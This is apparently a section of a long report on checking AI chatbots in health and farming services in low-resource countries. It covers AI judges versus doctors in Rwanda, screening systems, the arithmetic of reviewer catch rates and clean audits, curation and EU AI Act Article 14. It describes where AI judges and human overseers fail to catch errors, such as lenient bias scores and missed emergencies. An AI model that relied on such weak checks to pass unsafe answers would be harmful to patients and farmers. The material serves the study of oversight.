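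Irrelevant content was one of the two criteria on which the AI judges did worst. All of them except GPT-5 were too lenient about it, though they were better at detecting when something important was missing. Together with the preference for length, this leniency could distort a service over time, because developers who used Gemini's scores to choose between versions of a chatbot would tend to pick the wordier one.

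The other was demographic bias, meaning answers that treat patients differently because of their age, sex, ethnicity or income. The doctors saw some bias, but the AI judges gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score. The judges didn't fail in the same way on the criterion for local context, so a general lack of knowledge about Rwanda doesn't seem to explain the failure.

Combining the judges into a jury helped a little. The best weighted average matched the doctors on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit those same doctors' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A simple average of all five judges matched them on only one.

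The Kinyarwanda figures come from only 108 questions, and most of the changes are small. But the changes differ from judge to judge, which supports the advice in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) to validate each judge separately in each language. Researchers often skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual work or languages with little data, found that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much and commonly rely on only one.

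### Cheap and consistent

Claude, the most expensive AI judge, cost about 12 cents to check each answer in Kinyarwanda, while a doctor cost $9.17, about 75 times as much. Claude's check still cost far more than generating the answer, which cost less than half a cent. If 60,000 health workers each asked one question per working day, the answers would cost roughly $66,000 a year and Claude's checks about $1.8 million.

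The AI judges were also consistent. Repeated runs of the same model had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 out of 1. On the same measure, pairs of different AI judges averaged 0.53, pairs of doctors 0.32, and pairs of one AI judge and one doctor 0.22. A different measure, which treats each group as a whole, showed slightly higher agreement among the doctors (0.55) than among the AI judges (0.50), mainly because Gemini differed so much from the other AI judges.

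An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose doctors score four answers 5, 5, 3 and 3 for safety, and an AI judge scores them 3, 3, 5 and 5 on both of its runs. The judge would also pass an equivalence test based on averages, because its average is 4, the same as the doctors'. Yet it gives top marks to the two answers the doctors rated less safe. The real judges were not this bad, but a match on four criteria means only that the averages were close. Similarly, AI grades for farming answers resembled the agronomists' grades on average but not answer by answer.

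### How far the doctors agreed

Disagreement among the doctors limits how closely any judge can match them. If two doctors' scores correlate at *r* and differ only because each doctor makes independent errors, a judge that always gave the true score would correlate with either doctor at √*r*. Treating the doctors' 0.32 as a correlation gives a limit of about 0.57. The AI judges' 0.22 is well below that, so disagreement among the doctors explains only part of the judges' disagreement with them.

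This calculation is rough, because the doctors had discussed their scores and the AI judges had not. Discussion presumably brought the doctors' scores closer together, but the researchers kept no record of the original scores. If the doctors' agreement had been only 0.16 before the discussion, the limit would have been 0.40.

The doctors' scores are also imperfect. Williams and colleagues estimate that the doctors favoured human-written answers, even though they gave those answers lower scores overall. The researchers also acknowledge that an AI judge may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the doctors. Checking this would require a more reliable reference than six young doctors from one hospital, and many of these questions have no Rwandan guideline.

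### Giving the judge a reference

AI judges do better when they have something to check an answer against. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test that Williams and colleagues discuss, doctors wrote specific requirements for each question, such as naming a medicine and its dose. The judge only had to decide whether the answer met them, and GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria evaluated. This approach moved most of the expert work from checking answers to writing requirements, which are hard to write for questions that nobody has asked yet.

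A service that uses retrieval can give the judge its source documents instead. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in India. Their first AI judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers of "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated correct Indian guidelines as mistakes. Agreement improved substantially once the judge received the retrieved text and instructions to check claims against it instead of relying on its training.

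On 59 answers, the improved judge's correctness scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.29 points on a three-point scale, while the experts differed from one another by 0.27. After correction for chance, the judge agreed less with the experts than they did with one another (0.31 against 0.45). A judge like this will still miss errors in the documents themselves, such as the inconsistent doses in ASHABot's government-approved sources.

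### Letting the machine read first

An AI judge could help clinicians without replacing them by reading every answer and sending them only the doubtful ones. A country with few doctors could then still check every answer in some way. Williams and colleagues think juries might be justified where errors matter less, for example to rule out plainly unsuitable models.

The nearest test of this in a low-resource setting used records from a South African public hospital. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had AI models diagnose patients, then had a jury of three models score how risky those diagnoses would be if the ward doctors were right. A low score meant that the AI and the ward doctors disagreed about something important. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases, 54% of which the researchers had picked using these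 scores.

The specialists disagreed with the ward diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, and more often where the jury's score was low, so the scores helped to find doubtful cases. But a case in which the AI and the ward doctor made the same mistake would not be flagged, and the study doesn't report how many wrong diagnoses the specialists would have missed by reading only the flagged cases.

The jury also scored diagnoses with the specialists' own diagnosis as a reference. Of the diagnoses the specialists considered dangerous, it rated 4.2% (four of 95) as much safer, while a second panel of specialists did so for 16.7%. The second panel scored only 30 diagnoses in all, so its figure represents just one or two diagnoses and is weak evidence that the jury is safer than people. Having three models did not help much, since five of the eight dangerous diagnoses that got past at least one model got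 past at least two.

The jury's scores were about a point too low on average, and the researchers corrected them with a conversion curve based on 330 diagnoses that specialists had scored. A similar correction might have removed much of GPT-5's harshness and Gemini's leniency in Rwanda. It would not have helped with the scores for demographic bias, because nearly every answer had a perfect score, which left no ranking to adjust.

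Screening works much less well without a reference. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked at random. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only about a quarter of the time. The questions were in English and stronger models might do better, but the result is discouraging for services where omissions are the main danger.

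Noora Health, a non-profit in India, already uses machine screening every day, but for patients' messages rather than AI answers. Its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp and have to spot emergencies quickly. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the symptoms from a message and fixed rules written by clinicians determine whether they are an emergency. For example, reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency from the second trimester but not in the first.

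In a test on 427 messages, the system found 81% of the emergencies. An earlier version, in which the model decided directly from a list of danger signs, found 57%. Most of the improvement came from the clinicians' rules. The new system still missed about 28 of 147 emergencies, but nurses also answer the unflagged messages and could still notice them. A service that sent out every answer its AI judge passed, without a person reading it, would not have that protection.

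Between its launch in June 2026 and the study's publication in September, the system screened 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. In the earlier test, where clinicians decided what was an emergency, 38% of the flags were false alarms. Emergencies seem to be rarer among everyday messages, so one would expect a higher rate of false alarms in daily use than in the test. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, which may have made the flags more accurate, but the nurses may also be leaving some false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues say nurses can make mistakes under time pressure, and plan to have the nurses' corrections checked.

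## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Few of the other services have a backstop like Noora Health's nurses, and hardly any have measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

| Case | What was scarce | What people did | Coverage | Catch rate | Delay | Outcomes for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small languages | Clean text | Labelled samples of training text | 100 lines per language in each collection | Unmeasured | None for users | Unmeasured |
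| Farmer.Chat | Written local advice | Corrected answers used for training | All 11,966 expert answers; 15% of chat logs in 2024 | Unmeasured | None for users | Trial runs until March 2027 |
| Sierra Leone | Complete clinic records | Approved or changed allocations | All allocations, in principle | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Patients received 19% more medicine |
| DeepRare | Patients and specialists | Checked references | 180 cases | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
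| CataractBot | Facts about one hospital | Verified answers after sending | 92% | Unmeasured | 2.7 hours | Unmeasured |
| ASHABot | Experts' time | Answered what the chatbot couldn't | None of the automatic answers | Unmeasured | 58.6 hours | Unmeasured |
| AI Consult | Senior colleagues | Followed or rejected alerts | All red alerts, in principle | Avoided 40% to 79% of unsafe red alerts | 0 to 3 minutes per visit | No clear change |
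| Drafted replies | Facts about the patient | Edited and sent drafts | All drafts, in an experiment | About a third | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Rwanda | Doctors' time | Rated answers for a study | 524 questions | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

*Human review in the cases. "Unmeasured" means that the studies give no figure.*

Only the experiment with American doctors measured a catch rate directly, which was possible because the researchers had planted the errors. The AI Consult range is wide because nobody recorded which parts of the unsafe advice officers followed.

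Neither of the two studies that measured outcomes shows what human reviewers contributed, because neither compared reviewed AI output with unreviewed output. The Sierra Leone study compared a new way of allocating medicines with the old one, and the Nairobi study compared officers who had the AI with officers who didn't.

### Errors that remain after review

Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong, an error rate *e* of 5%. Reviewers read a share *r* of the answers (the coverage) and correct a share *d* of the errors in what they read (the catch rate). They therefore remove *erd* of the errors, and the share of answers that are still wrong is:

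e − erd = e(1 − rd)

If a service produces 50 wrong answers and its reviewers read everything but catch only a third of the errors, as the American doctors did, about 33 wrong answers remain. If a second service also produces 50, and its reviewers read 40% of the answers and catch 90% of the errors in those, 32 remain. The second service is slightly safer, although it would look less well supervised.

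Reading fewer answers doesn't always help. Reviewers who read 40% of the answers have two and a half times as long for each one, but they catch more errors overall only if their catch rate rises by more than the same factor, from 33% to over 83%. A reviewer who has never seen the pesticide leaflet won't find the right dose by looking at the answer for longer.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers are as likely as right ones to reach a reviewer. ASHABot's wrong answers never reached the nurse-midwives, so for those answers *r* was zero.

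Reviewers can also spoil correct answers. If they wrongly change or reject a share *f* of the correct answers they read, the total share of bad results is:

e(1 − rd) + r(1 − e)f

If *f* is 2%, full review spoils 19 of the 950 correct answers and brings the total number of wrong answers to 52, slightly more than with no review. The service with 40% coverage spoils about eight and ends up with 40 wrong answers.

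At any level of coverage, review reduces the total number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 5% error rate and a catch rate of a third, reviewers must spoil less than about 1.75% of correct answers. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.3%. This calculation counts all errors equally, but missing a diabetic emergency is far worse than deleting a harmless tip about diet. A service might therefore reasonably accept many false alarms to catch a few dangerous errors.

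Reviewers can reject far more correct answers than wrong ones. In the experiment with mock-up chatbots in Rajasthan, health workers would have rejected 41% of the wrong advice on routine questions and 15% of the correct advice. If 3% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, as in ASHABot's early testing, then at those rates they would reject 12 wrong answers and 148 correct ones in every 1,000. By this count, their judgement would do more good than harm only if over 27% of the answers were wrong. The real harm is probably smaller, because a health worker who rejects correct advice may call a nurse or do the right thing anyway. The officers in Nairobi also rejected far more safe alerts than they avoided unsafe ones.

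### What a clean audit proves

Many services check a sample of answers instead. Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, each answer has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit, we can set this chance at 5%:

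(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 checks without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

A check of 60 merged CataractBot answers found no failures, but the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. In the Nairobi trial, Agweyu and colleagues report that reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. That is reassuring for one chain of clinics, but the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is about one in 1,600, or some 640 cases in a million visits.

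Small audits are especially likely to miss rare, severe errors. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of finding none. The auditor would need to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a service like Farmer.Chat, which has answered more than 1.5 million questions, that error rate would mean more than 1,500 dangerous answers.

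Even a few hundred questions give only a rough estimate of how often rare errors occur. Singh and colleagues found at most two large dosing errors per 200 pesticide questions, or 1%, but a true rate of about 3% could also produce that result.

The rule of three accounts for chance in sampling but assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, therefore advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a count is zero. If auditors catch only a share *d* of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), where *n* is the sample size.

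Penda's own team audited 99 responses and found none harmful, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful responses. This is well below the 7.8% that outside doctors later found. If the team had caught only a third of the harmful responses, its upper bound would have been 9%, and the two results would be compatible.

Complaints from users can't replace an audit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The small number of complaints in the Farmer.Chat survey is similarly weak evidence of accuracy.

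### Something to check against

In some of the clearest cases of people catching AI errors, they could check the output against independent evidence. A Wikipedia editor opened the book that a translated article cited, and a certified laboratory tested the genetic explanations in Boston. Officials in Sierra Leone had no physical count of each clinic's stock, so they couldn't easily tell whether a strange allocation came from a faulty record.

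Evaluations tend to focus on the qualities that are easiest to check. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people and an AI judge rated 100 answers to public health questions. Factual consistency was the hardest quality for both the people and the judge to rate reliably, so the researchers concentrated on completeness and faithfulness. In retrieval systems, faithfulness usually means agreement with the retrieved documents. A reviewer can check this by reading the documents, but a faithful answer can still be wrong if the documents are wrong.

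Reviewers may have the information they need and still not use it. Fifteen of the 20 American doctors missed the child's diabetic emergency, even though they could read the message describing it.

### Time and incentives

CataractBot's delays came mostly from waiting for an expert to become available. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, experts who rejected an answer took an average of 1.6 minutes to supply a correction, but verification took 160 minutes. The software passed 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones to a second expert. ASHABot required three nurse-midwives to agree, which made its delays worse. Ramjee and colleagues found that a midwife took 31 hours on average to reply, and a consensus answer took almost twice as long.

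Drafting software can create extra work for the doctors it is supposed to help. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply.

In the planted-error experiment, 80% of doctors still agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Some of that reduction could come from checking the drafts less.

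Incentives help explain why equally busy people behaved differently. CataractBot's experts could save themselves work by correcting general answers, whereas ASHABot's midwives gained almost nothing by replying. Even CataractBot's experts marked 18 answers as wrong without correcting them. Patients learned that these answers were wrong but not what the right ones were, so these cases don't count as catches. Penda's coaching suggests that a service can change reviewers' behaviour without changing its model.

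### When experts disagree

The error rate and the catch rate both depend on who decides what counts as an error. For example, two doctors disagreed about whether the same advice on washing hair after eye surgery was correct.

Reviewers also disagree about whether an AI should have admitted it didn't know. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians rated whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. They agreed on 74% of them, or 0.47 out of 1 after correction for chance. All four AI judges in the study were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A developer who relied on those judges could therefore conclude that a chatbot was suitably cautious when the stricter clinician would have called it overconfident.

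The choice of reference can change the result even more. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A report could give either figure as the judge's "agreement with experts".

### How corrections and mistakes spread

A doctor's correction to an AI draft usually helps only one patient. When an officer in Nairobi rejects a bad alert, the same alert can still appear for the next patient. CataractBot's corrections could help later patients, because a senior surgeon reviewed 290 of the experts' answers and approved 205 for the knowledge base.

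Curation's main advantage over auditing is that an answer checked once can be reused many times. Suppose an agronomist spends ten minutes verifying an answer that a chatbot then gives to 500 farmers. An auditor who spent 20 seconds on each reply would need almost three hours. The agronomist can also look up the leaflet or phone a colleague while nobody is waiting, and she has a reason to be thorough because a good answer saves her from correcting the same mistake again.

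But if the curator writes the wrong dose, all 500 farmers may receive it, whereas an auditor who misses a wrong dose in one reply affects only one farmer. Even if curated and audited services had the same average error rate, the curated service's mistakes would be more concentrated, so many growers of one crop could damage their fields in the same week. An auditor who compares replies with the knowledge base won't notice the curator's error because the replies will match, as with CataractBot's wrong phone number.

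Disagreement also causes more trouble in curation than in auditing. Two auditors who apply different standards can affect only the replies they review, but if two curators enter different advice, the chatbot may give either answer to anyone. The curators have to choose one answer or record when each applies.

Curation also brings the least benefit for the effort when questions are rare. On Farmer.Chat, a typical question type from the most common fifth comes up about nine times as often as a typical one from the rest. Singh and colleagues call expert curation the main bottleneck for systems like theirs, so agronomists are unlikely to get through the rare questions. The model probably has the least data on those questions.

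Good records make curation mistakes easier to repair. Digital Green stores the origin of every synthetic fact, so staff can find the affected facts when a manual changes. An auditor can trace a bad reply to its source instead of correcting only the reply.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act includes a general rule on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk. The people assigned to this must be able to:

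- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

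These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A farming chatbot would probably fall outside both groups, and most of the services in the table operate outside the EU, but the duties are still a useful standard to compare them with.

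Most of the reviewers in these cases could already override the AI, and many still missed its errors. Awareness of automation bias doesn't seem to be enough either. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that taught them to question AI output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their accuracy. A second reviewer should help more. If two people each caught a third of errors independently, together they would catch 56%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would see the same persuasive output. Article 14 requires two people only for biometric identification.

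The best argument for such a rule is that reviewers can't create the conditions for good oversight by themselves. A reviewer who notices an error can't correct it without the power to override the system, and only the provider can build in a way to stop the system or explain its limits. A law can require these things before the system goes on sale. The word "effectively" may also allow regulators to ask for proof that oversight works.

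The best argument against relying on it is that a company could provide everything on the list and still have reviewers who miss two-thirds of the errors. Their approval would make the system look safer than it was, and they might be blamed when something went wrong. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems.

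The second argument seems stronger for now, because Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure a catch rate. Technical standards could add such a test. But the Council of the EU says in the amending law that preparation of those standards has been delayed, so companies don't yet know in detail what they will have to demonstrate.
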